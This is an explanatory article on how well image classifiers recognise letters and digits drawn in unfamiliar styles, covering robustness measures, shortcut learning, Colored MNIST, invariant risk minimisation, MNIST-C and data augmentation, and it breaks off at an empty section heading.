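# How well image classifiers recognise symbols drawn in unfamiliar styles

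## What counts as a change of style, and how robustness to it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Classifiers that read letters and digits were an early practical success of neural networks, and they now make very few mistakes on familiar fonts and handwriting. They often do worse when a letter appears in a typeface, slant or stroke width that their training images lacked. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022), a paper about a program that generates images of printed characters, lists unseen font styles among the known weaknesses of systems that read text in photographs.

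Researchers disagree about why classifiers fail on unfamiliar styles and how to prevent it. Some think classifiers rely on surface appearance, while others think the training images have too little variety. A third group thinks a model has to represent strokes and parts, and a fourth thinks it should adjust to each new style it encounters. Testing any of these claims requires a rule for which changes count as style and a way to count failures.

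### Symbol, glyph and style

In Times New Roman, a capital A has small feet, a thin left leg and a thick right one. In Arial, it has no feet and its legs are equally thick. A hurried writer may round off the top or let the crossbar miss one side, and a shop sign may show the letter in red on brick. An English reader recognises all of these as an A. The abstract character A is the symbol, and each of its drawn forms is a glyph. Style is everything about a glyph's image that can vary without changing which symbol it is, including font, slant, stroke width, size, colour, background and blur.

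The Unicode standard, which assigns a code to each character in computer text, rests on the same distinction. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design principles, gives several examples. An Arabic letter takes different glyphs depending on whether it stands alone or at the start, middle or end of a word. The lowercase Cyrillic п usually has one italic form in Russia and another in Serbia. The Chinese character for "bone" has different shapes in different typefaces, some preferred in China and some in Japan, but they all share one code. So a change of style is not always a small change to a standard shape.

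Sun and colleagues put the relation into a formula:

$$x = f(y, z)$$

Here $y$ is the symbol, $z$ the style and $x$ the resulting image. The generator picks a style, then a symbol, and draws the image. A classifier has to infer $y$ from $x$, whatever $z$ is. Often the style and symbol are picked independently, so knowing the style doesn't help predict the symbol. But if a data set pairs certain symbols with certain styles, a classifier can score well by recognising the style instead of the symbol.

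### When a change alters the symbol

An image's label is the correct answer attached to it. A change to the image is label-preserving if a human reader still names the same symbol afterwards. Sun and colleagues use essentially this definition. Relying on human judgement seems right because writing is a human convention, but the definition doesn't fit some cases well.

A 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but most readers will call it a 9 if it is upside down. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers, therefore left out all rotations when preparing photographs of house numbers, calling rotation a "wrong invariance" for such digits. It also left out sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame can look like a 3.

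*Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) measured how well a linear classifier separates 6s from 9s after training on rotated copies. When the copies kept their original labels, the error was 13%. When each rotation had its own label, so that "upside-down 6" and "6" were different answers, the error fell to 1.1%. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so the 6s in that data were evidently not exact inversions of the 9s. In a font where they are, an upside-down 6 and an upright 9 are the same image, and no classifier can tell from $x$ alone which $y$ produced it.

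Most tasks don't need a total ban on rotation, because the effect of a change depends heavily on its size. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls a change "safe" if it keeps the label, and notes that even a shift is unsafe if it moves the object out of view. For MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) cautiously limited training rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to two pixels, since a larger shift might cut off part of the digit. The same paper notes that a better method is to measure each image's blank margins and keep shifts within them.

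Rotation at least starts from an image that everybody can read, but a capital I and a small l can be impossible to tell apart in a plain typeface. *Neural capacity limits on the responses to memory interference during working memory*, a psychology experiment using letters, used Courier partly because the two are indistinguishable in fonts such as Arial. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, a study of drug names, adds the digit 1, which looks the same as both in Gill Sans MT and Bauhaus 93. A reader who sees one of these strokes in isolation cannot name the symbol, so it makes little sense to ask whether the reader "still" names it. The surrounding words would identify the symbol, but a classifier of single characters does not receive them as input.

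Test designers can drop pairs of lookalike characters or merge their labels. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table, meant for catching spoofed names, that could help with either. It maps each character to a prototype, and two strings count as confusable if they reduce to the same prototypes. The digit 1, for example, maps to lowercase l. The table is sometimes too broad, because if one string resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third also count as confusable.

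*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017), which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, includes two versions that label the same images differently. One has 62 classes: ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 small letters. The other has 47, because it merges the capital and small forms of fifteen letters that look alike in both cases, such as C, O and S. The difference between C and c is therefore one of symbol in the first version and one of style in the second. The merger joins I to i and L to l, so capital I and small l stay in separate classes even though they can look alike.

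Mirroring turns a b into a d, but it turns an f into a shape that is not a Latin letter, and most people would probably still call that shape a badly written f. *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* (Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo, 2025) reviews experiments in which a string of letters flashes up too briefly to notice before a word appears. Fluent adults recognised the word more slowly when one letter in the string was mirrored than when the string was the word itself, and this held for f, r and t as well as for b, d and p. Children in the second to fourth grades showed no such slowing. These experiments measure automatic letter processing rather than how people name letters, but they suggest that "a human reader" should mean a fluent one.

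Someone who reads the script should judge whether a change affects only a symbol's style. People who read only Tamil or Thai, which have no mirrored letters, discriminate mirror images poorly, according to *The inhibition of mirror generalization of letters in school-aged children*. Scripts and notations also differ in which changes turn one symbol into another, so no single list of permitted changes will suit them all. In Plains Cree syllabics, the rotation of the basic shape gives the vowel, so ᐱ, ᐳ, ᐸ and ᐯ are four different syllables, as r12a's *UCAS, Plains Cree* explains. Some mathematical arrows are only 45 degrees apart, so *On-line Recognition of Handwritten Mathematical Symbols* (2015) keeps rotations under 22.5 degrees. That paper also warns that rescaling can confuse π with Π. The Chinese characters 士 and 土 differ in the length of the lower horizontal line, which the Unicode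 Consortium treats as a difference in actual shape. Lengthening a stroke, which is harmless in most Latin letters, can therefore produce a different Chinese character.

### How a classifier learns and answers

To a neural network an image is a list of numbers; an MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, 784 in all. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and hands the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces one score $s_k$ for each possible symbol $k$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

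$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The symbol with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training begins with random weights and a large set of labelled images. For each image, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, commonly $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave the correct symbol. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this over many passes through the images.

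Nothing in this loss refers to style. A font missing from the training images adds no term to it, so training determines the network's behaviour on that font only through whatever the font shares with those in the training images. Softmax also makes the probabilities sum to 1 over the listed symbols, so the network will name one of them even for a meaningless squiggle, unless its designer has added a class for "none of these".

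### Measures of robustness

The basic measure is accuracy on held-out styles, the share of correct answers on test images whose styles were all absent from training. It should be reported alongside accuracy on familiar styles, which is measured on new images in styles that the training set did include. Both depend on how the tester divides the data. The American standards institute NIST collected the handwriting behind MNIST from census employees and high-school students, and suggested keeping the students' digits, which were harder, for testing. As Cohen and colleagues recount, the makers of MNIST pooled the two groups and drew new training and test sets from the mixture, and EMNIST follows the same method. An ordinary MNIST score therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model trained on the employees' digits would read the students' digits.

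Two numbers summarise the gap. Write $A_{in}$ for accuracy on familiar styles and $A_{out}$ for accuracy on held-out ones. The accuracy drop is $A_{in} - A_{out}$, in percentage points. The error ratio compares the mistakes instead:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - A_{out}}{1 - A_{in}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 98% right in familiar fonts and 94% in new ones. The drop is four points, which sounds mild. But the errors have gone from 2 in every hundred characters to 6, so the error ratio is 3, and somebody correcting the output by hand has three times the work. The same drop can also mean very little, as these invented cases show:

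| Familiar styles | Held-out styles | Accuracy drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 1.1 |
| 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.4 points | 3.0 |

The ratio is unreliable when errors are rare. With only 100 test images in each group, error rates of 2% and 6% mean two mistakes and six, and much of the difference could be luck. Wrong labels also distort the ratio. Cohen and colleagues remark that accuracies above 99.7%, which several groups have reported on MNIST, call the labels into question. If a classifier makes 30 apparent errors on familiar styles and 60 on an equally large held-out set, the ratio is 2. But if 15 of the errors in each set are really mistakes in the labels, the true ratio is 45 to 15, or 3. It is safer to report both accuracies, from which readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

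Consistency across styles does not depend on whether the answers are correct. In its strict form, it is the share of symbols for which the model gives the same answer in every style tested. This gets harder to satisfy as styles are added, so some testers may prefer to measure the share of pairs of answers that agree. If a model reads an A drawn in four styles as A, A, A and R, the symbol fails the strict measure, but three of the six possible pairs agree, which gives 50%.

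A fully consistent model is invariant to style, but it isn't necessarily useful. A classifier that labels every A as B, every B as C, and so on round to Z, which it labels as A, whatever the font, slant or colour, has 100% consistency and 0% accuracy. Models can also have the same accuracy but different consistency, which is less obvious and probably matters more in practice. On a test of 20 symbols in 10 styles each, or 200 images, two models that each make 20 mistakes are both 90% accurate. If the first misclassifies one image of every symbol, its strict consistency is 0%. If the second misclassifies all ten images of two symbols, giving each symbol the same wrong label every time, its strict consistency is 100%. Their worst-case accuracy, the share of symbols recognised correctly in every style, also differs, at 0% for the first and 90% for the second.

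Average accuracy can also hide how many individual predictions differ between two models tested on the same images. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) compared a digit classifier with another whose training included rotated copies. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the second model correctly classified 57 that the first got wrong and misclassified 18 that the first got right. The net gain was 39 images, or 0.39 percentage points, although 75 outcomes changed. Over nine training runs from different random starts, the first model got those 57 images right only 19.5% of the time, so most of the corrections were not chance changes on borderline images.

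### Two uses for altered test images

"Augmenting at test time" has two meanings. In one, the tester alters the images to make the test harder, for instance by slanting every letter by 15 degrees. The model receives only one altered version of each image, and its accuracy on these images measures its robustness to the change.

The term test-time augmentation normally has the other sense, in which the alterations are meant to help the network classify the image. The program makes several altered copies of a test image, runs the network on each and averages the probabilities. Suppose the network wrongly reads an untidy 4 as a 9, giving probabilities of 0.45 for 4 and 0.55 for 9. On two slightly shifted copies, it gives 4 probabilities of 0.70 and 0.65. The average for 4 across all three images is 0.60, so the combined answer is right. This takes three runs of the network instead of one. A paper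 that reports accuracy should state whether it used this averaging, since the averaging is part of the system under test.

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image only helps if the alterations preserve the label. If the copies are the four quarter-turns of an image, the average is the same whichever of the four the program starts from, so the system is perfectly invariant to quarter-turns without further training. But in a font whose 9 is an upside-down 6, it will also produce the same probabilities for an image of either digit, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

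## The view that classifiers rely on surface appearance

Any feature of an image that raises the probability a classifier gives to the correct symbol lowers its training loss, whether that feature is the arrangement of the strokes, the colour of the ink or the position of the letter in the frame. If two features predict the labels equally well in the training images, those images don't show which one the designer intended the classifier to use. Some researchers conclude that a network can score very well without learning the shapes of the symbols, and that this is why it fails on unfamiliar styles.

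### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this view a general form in terms of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not after a distribution shift (a difference between the training and test images). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the frame, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to tell them apart: outline, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear in any corner, so it had learned to use location.

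Test images from the same source as the training images could not have exposed this, because all three rules pass such a test. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask for tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and are hard enough that most current models do poorly.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute a network's learning location rather than outline to its design, its training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. Once a network has learned one good feature, the usual loss does little to make it learn a second. If location alone already brings the probability of the correct answer to 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and learning the outline as well could hardly lower it. The usual training methods also tend to find simple functions first. The network's design matters because it makes some features easier to use than others. The star-and-moon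 network had a separate weight for every pixel, which made location easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, could not have relied on location in this way.

They also argue that enlarging a data set doesn't by itself remove shortcuts, since more images from the same source tend to contain the same correlations. They made this claim in 2020. The experiments described below, which date from 2017 to 2022, don't test it on systems like the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Those experiments mostly used networks trained from scratch on one set of small images.

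The paper's advice on interpreting results comes from animal psychology. Rats, which see colour poorly, seemed in one experiment to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart, but they were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues likewise propose that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. This is a sensible default, but it only settles who has to provide the evidence. A high score on MNIST doesn't show whether a network has learned the shapes of digits or taken a shortcut.

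### House numbers with part of the image removed

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tried to measure how far convolutional networks depend on surface features. They changed the statistics of an image while keeping the digit in it readable to people.

Jo and Bengio used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of brightness, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Most of the energy in a photograph is in the broad waves, so the picture can remain recognisable after many of the fine ones are deleted. They made two altered versions of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The low-frequency version keeps only the broadest waves, about 60 of the 1,024 in each colour channel, and looks blurred. For the randomly filtered version, they selected waves to delete, each with a probability of 10%, and deleted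 the same ones from every image. They left out MNIST because its digits became hard to recognise after filtering.

They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all of them. These are the error rates of their largest network, which had 200 layers:

| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1.88% | 8.31% | 2.42% |
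| Low-frequency | 3.56% | 4.90% | 4.77% |
| Randomly filtered | 2.95% | 9.85% | 1.96% |
| All three | 1.94% | 4.87% | 2.06% |

A network trained on unfiltered digits made more than four times as many errors on blurred digits as on unfiltered ones. A 92-layer network did almost the same, so the extra depth hardly helped. Jo and Bengio took this as evidence that networks learn surface regularities rather than abstract concepts. The 28-percentage-point gap in their abstract comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The largest gap for digits was 7.9 points.

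Surface statistics seem to explain only part of the loss in the low-frequency column. A network trained on blurred digits still misread 4.90% of new blurred ones. Training on blurred digits therefore recovers 3.4 of the 6.4 points that the unfiltered network lost, and the other 3.0 may reflect information that the filter removed. The network trained on blurred digits also made fewer errors on unfiltered digits than on blurred ones, although it had never trained on an unfiltered digit, as one would expect if blurring makes some digits harder for any reader. Jo and Bengio supported their claim of legibility with sample images rather than a count of people's mistakes. The evidence for surface statistics is much clearer on CIFAR-10, where training on blurred photographs recovered about 16 of the 18 points lost.

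Jo and Bengio's reading of the last row is harder to accept. Training on all three versions brought the error on each close to the best in its column. They doubted that this network had learned anything more abstract, and thought it more likely that it had acquired a "superficial robustness" to the two filters. They may be right, but if failure on filtered digits is evidence of surface learning, success on them should be some evidence against it. They argued that some further alteration would probably open a new gap. This prediction can be tested, and the MNIST-C experiments described below bear on it.

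### Colored MNIST

Blurring changes both a digit's edges and its surface, so an error on a blurred digit could come from either change. Colour can change while the outline stays the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used this property in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to build Colored MNIST, a test in which colour predicts the label better than shape does during training but is misleading at test time.

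The task has only two labels, and a program prepares each image in four steps:

1. It gives digits from 0 to 4 a provisional label of 0, and digits from 5 to 9 a provisional label of 1.
2. It flips this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which counts as correct from then on.
3. It copies the final label to a colour code, and flips the code with a probability that depends on the data set: 20% in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.
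4. It colours the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Shape therefore predicts the final label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. The table shows what this does to 1,000 images of digits from 5 to 9, on average, in the 90% training set and in the test set:

| Colour | Training, label 1 | Training, label 0 | Test, label 1 | Test, label 0 |
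|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 675 | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| Green | 75 | 225 | 675 | 25 |

The shape of a green 7 suggests label 1, but 225 of the 300 green training images have label 0, so a network that minimises its training errors should answer 0. (In the 80% training set the majority is smaller, 200 of 350, but the answer is the same.) In the test set, 675 of the 700 green images have label 1, so answering 0 for green images is nearly always wrong. Classifying by colour gets 100 of the 1,000 test images right.

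Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the best predictor for the combined training data. On a scale from −1 to +1, its output has a magnitude of 0.89 when shape and colour agree, and 0.31 in the direction of the colour when they disagree. The predictor therefore always follows the colour, and it is wrong 90% of the time when the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

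Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the full images, ten times for each method:

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale copies | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The 17.1% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network was following the colour and not just failing to recognise the digits. Its training accuracy of 87.4% shows that it had also memorised some individual images, since no rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% on new images from the two training sets together. That may be why it did a little better after the reversal than the 10% that following colour alone would give.

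This result depends on the 25% of labels that were flipped. Without the flips, shape would predict every label, and a network would be much less likely to learn to use colour. Colored MNIST therefore shows that ordinary training favours the more predictive feature, even when a person would call it irrelevant. It doesn't show that networks favour surface features over shape when both predict the label equally well. The stars and moons experiment comes closer to showing that, but only for location and in one small network. No sensible collection of fonts has a quarter of its labels wrong, so the drop in accuracy on Colored MNIST can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a new typeface.

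### Invariant risk minimisation

The method in the second row of the table uses the difference between the two training sets. Arjovsky and colleagues object that mixing the writers, as the makers of MNIST did, throws away useful information. If the images from each source stay separate, a program can look for features that relate to the label in the same way in every source. Arjovsky and colleagues call each source an environment, which for letters might be one font or one group of writers.

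Split the network into a part $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is then the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition on the right requires a single classifier to be the best possible for these features in every training environment. Colour fails this condition because the best classifier for a red digit would give label 1 a probability of 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, and no single classifier can do both. Shape meets the condition because the best probability is 0.75 in both environments.

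Solving this exactly is impractical, because every candidate $\Phi$ would require a search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the final score, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss as $w$ changes. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

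A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every image also has a penalty of zero, since multiplying a score of zero changes nothing. Too large a $\lambda$ can therefore lead to a network that has learned nothing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports losses of 0.69 in both training and testing for the penalty method on Colored MNIST, which matches the loss of such a constant guess, the natural logarithm of 2. Ordinary training has a higher test loss of 1.44 because confident answers based on colour greatly increase the loss after the reversal.

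The 66.9% also depended on finding suitable settings. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related method, lists the original experiment's settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials and include a $\lambda$ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to write the IRM paper, examined the effect of choosing such settings by a stated rule. Their test program, DomainBed, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and selected the best in several ways. When they selected by accuracy on held-back images from the training environments, IRM got 10.1% right with reversed colours and ordinary training got 10.0%. When they selected by accuracy on images with reversed colours, IRM got 65.2% and ordinary training got 30.0%.

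On held-back training images from Colored MNIST, a network that uses colour scores about 85%, while a perfect shape reader scores 75%. A tester who picks the network with the higher score will therefore discard the shape reader. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can produce a network that mostly ignores colour, but to recognise it, the tester may need images in which the link between colour and label has changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept choosing models by their scores on test data as a valid way to compare methods, and they argue that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete.

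*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) later obtained nearly the same result on DomainBed, 10.2% for IRM against 10.0%. However, these experiments do not exactly repeat the 2019 one. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that DomainBed uses the same coloured digits under completely different experimental settings. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on its own coloured digits, dividing them into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while a greyscale model worked perfectly.

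Theoretical work found problems that better settings would not fix. Kamath and colleagues constructed a two-bit case in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. When the colours are reversed, the exact form of IRM has a loss of 0.18 and ordinary training 0.28. The version that the penalty approximates, which keeps the strict condition but allows only linear final classifiers, has a loss of 0.38. All three still give the same answers because shape is the stronger feature here, so the reversal harms their confidence but not their accuracy. Kamath and colleagues report that the problem persists when the penalty replaces the strict condition. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with several features that vary between environments. In the linear case, IRM is certain to discard these features only if the training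 environments outnumber them. If the same held for letters, a designer would need more training fonts than there are independent ways for fonts to differ, which could be many. For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty, match the ideal predictor on the training environments, and still get almost everything wrong once the correlations reverse. The proof does not show that training usually finds such predictors.

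Removing the colour worked better than IRM in every comparison here that included both. But it works only because the designer knows which feature to remove and has a simple way to remove it. There is no equally simple way to remove the font from a letter while keeping the letter.

### MNIST-C

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tested digit classifiers on changes that are not correlated with the labels. It applied 15 alterations to the MNIST test images. Some move or distort the digit: shear (a slant), rotation, scaling and translation (a shift). Others add random noise, blur, fog, spatter, extra brightness, a zigzag or a dotted line, or invert the pixels in a vertical stripe. The last, Canny edges, replaces each solid stroke with its outline, which makes it the closest of the 15 to a new typeface. Seven of the 15 are adapted from ImageNet-C, a similar test for photographs introduced in *Benchmarking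 Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).

An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.2% of the unaltered digits correctly. Mu and Gilmer report a mean accuracy of 91.2% on MNIST-C, but this average includes the unaltered images. Mean accuracy over the 15 alterations alone is 90.7%, so the error rate is 9.3%, about twelve times the 0.8% on unaltered digits. Accuracy varied widely between alterations. It was 97.7% on slanted digits, 67.2% on outlined digits and 56.3% on shifted digits. Shifts and outlines together account for more than half of the network's errors on altered images. Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each alteration so that it would lower accuracy, so these figures don't measure how often the network would fail under everyday conditions.

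They tested five other models designed to withstand adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. Three were convolutional networks trained on such images. The others were a capsule network and ABS, a model that compares an image with digits it can generate. All five did worse than the ordinary network, with mean accuracies from 77.6% to 82.5%. One of the adversarially trained networks fell to 10.4% on brightened digits, about the same as guessing at random among ten digits. Earlier work had found that a network of this kind treats every pixel as either dark or light, with the boundary near the middle of the range. This stops small changes to a pixel from having any effect, but extra brightness can push the whole background over the boundary. On outlined digits, though, the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one, at about 80% to 83%.

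Mu and Gilmer also retrained the ordinary network with altered images, using a larger collection of 31 alterations from which they had picked the 15. The table gives its accuracy on some of them:

| Alteration | No altered training images | Trained on the 30 others | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Canny edges | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |
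| Glass blur | 94.0% | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| Scaling | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Shear | 97.7% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

Training the network on 30 of the 31 alterations raised its accuracy on the remaining one from 90.4% to only 91.7%, averaged over all 31. This largely supports Jo and Bengio's prediction that a network trained to handle some alterations will still fail on a new one. Shifts were an exception, as accuracy on them rose by 31 points even though the network had not been trained on shifted images.

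### From a fall in accuracy to its cause

Jo and Bengio's argument, which people could also apply to MNIST-C, has four steps:

1. The alteration preserves the symbol, because people still read it correctly.
2. The model's accuracy falls.
3. A model that recognised symbols by their shape would have stayed accurate.
4. Therefore the model relied on surface appearance.

The accuracy figures establish only the second step. The first step is false if the alteration destroyed information that any reader would need. The third is false if the model uses shape but can't apply what it has learned to strokes unlike those in its training images.

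Retraining a network on the altered images is a good way to check whether the alterations removed information. On MNIST-C, retraining restored accuracy to between 98.6% and 99.4% for each of the 15 alterations, so the images still contained nearly all the information required to classify them. On the blurred house numbers, it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Retraining doesn't show that people can read the images, however, because a network might learn to use traces that no person would notice. Showing that people can read them requires a test with human readers. Mu and Gilmer looked through the images themselves and judged that a majority of the network's errors were on digits that are easy for people, so some of the other errors may have been on digits that people would find hard to read.

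Retraining cannot rule out the other explanation, because a network that had used shape all along would also improve with practice on outlined digits. Colored MNIST can separate the two explanations because it keeps the same shapes as in training and changes only the surface feature. The greyscale network's 73.0% accuracy shows that the shapes still carry the information, and no unfamiliar shape appears. Accuracy far below guessing also shows that the wrong answers follow the colour, which would not be expected from lost information or poor extrapolation. Tests with cue-conflict images, in which two features such as texture and outline point to different answers, use the same principle without first teaching the network a false correlation.

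The shifted digits show that the four steps can lead to a false conclusion even when the first two hold. Shifting a digit does not change its stroke width, texture or outline, and retraining shows that a network can still learn to read the shifted digits. Yet accuracy fell by 43 points, more than for any other alteration. The network must have depended on the digit's position, even though it was convolutional, a design that Geirhos and colleagues had expected to prevent a location shortcut. A convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole image, but its final layers often have separate weights for each position. Dependence on position fits the general idea of a shortcut, but it is not reliance on surface appearance in Jo and Bengio's sense.

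The third step may not even be true of people. Jo and Bengio caution against comparing networks with human readers, who have seen objects in many kinds of lighting, from many angles and in partial view. An adult who reads a blurred 7 has seen many blurred things before, but the networks that failed on blurred house numbers had not trained on any images that Jo and Bengio had filtered.

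## The view that varied training images are enough

Some researchers think that networks fail on unfamiliar styles mainly because they have been trained on only a few, whereas human readers have seen many. They propose training on so many styles that only the symbol's shape still predicts the label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) state a strong version of this idea in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. They give training images random textures, treating each texture as a new style and the supply of textures as infinite.

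### The loss when styles vary

Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the training program draws styles. In the notation used earlier, where $f(y, z)$ is the image of symbol $y$ in style $z$, the training loss averaged over styles is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[-\ln p_y\big(f(y, z)\big)\right]$$

Most designers have a fixed set of images and no program that can draw any symbol in any style. They approximate the average with training augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images with their labels unchanged. The training program usually chooses a new random alteration each time it uses an image.

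Colored MNIST shows why this could work. In the 90% training set, red mostly went with label 1 and green with label 0. If the program copies each of the 1,000 images of digits from 5 to 9 in the other colour and keeps the label, there are 1,000 red images and 1,000 green ones. In each colour, 750 have label 1 and 250 have label 0. Colour no longer predicts the label, so the network does best by using shape.

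The argument holds only if the program picks styles independently of symbols and varies every feature that could mislead the network. Recolouring digits doesn't stop a network from relying on their position. The loss is also an average, so it can be low even if the network fails completely on rare styles. If the network gives the correct symbol a probability of only 0.01 in one style out of a hundred, that style adds less than 0.05 to the loss.

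### The consistency penalty

The loss above rewards correct answers in each style separately. A designer can also ask for equal predictions on two altered versions, $x'$ and $x''$, of the same image:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x') + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, p(x'')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a network gives one version of an A probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for R, and the other version 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the ordinary loss.

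Xu and colleagues thought that forcing two versions to agree might be too strict. They made three altered copies of each image and penalised the divergence of each copy's prediction from the average of the three predictions. They took this form of penalty from an earlier method called AugMix. They applied the ordinary loss to only one copy and set $\lambda$ to 10.

The penalty doesn't use the label. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a penalty of zero, so the network has to learn to classify correctly from the ordinary loss. The penalty can also lower accuracy on some styles. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, Xu and colleagues trained on three of the four styles and tested on the fourth. Adding the penalty to their mixed method raised accuracy on sketches from 69.7% to 72.0% but lowered it on photographs from 86.6%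 to 81.8%. Texture helps to identify an object in a photograph, and the penalty had made the network rely on it less. This should matter less for letters, because their texture normally doesn't help to identify them.

### Moving, bending and thickening the strokes

An affine distortion can shift, rotate, scale and slant an image by applying the same linear rule to every point. To slant a letter, the program moves each point sideways in proportion to its height. With a factor of 0.25, the top of a letter 20 pixels tall moves five pixels and the bottom stays where it is. To fill in each pixel of the new image, the program finds the matching point in the original and interpolates between the nearest pixels.

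Affine distortion varies slant, size, proportions and position. It keeps straight strokes straight and parallel strokes parallel, so it cannot turn Arial into Times New Roman or make steady handwriting look shaky. It also does not change colour or texture.

Elastic distortion bends the strokes. The program draws a random displacement for each pixel, blurs the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same direction, and multiplies the result by a chosen strength. Heavy blurring moves the whole digit almost as one piece, while very little leaves the strokes ragged. Moderate blurring produces changes that resemble the natural variation of handwriting. But elastic distortion doesn't add serifs, close an open 4 or put a crossbar on a 7.

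A program can thicken white strokes on a black background by replacing each pixel with the brightest value in the 3-by-3 block around it, or thin them by using the darkest value. Each operation moves every edge by one pixel, so a stroke three pixels wide becomes five or one. This mainly changes the weight of a glyph, but it can also destroy the symbol, since thickening may fill the hole in a small e and thinning removes any stroke two pixels wide or less. A designer therefore has to match the strength of the operation to the size of the images, as with rotations and shifts.

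### Sampling fonts and restyling the results

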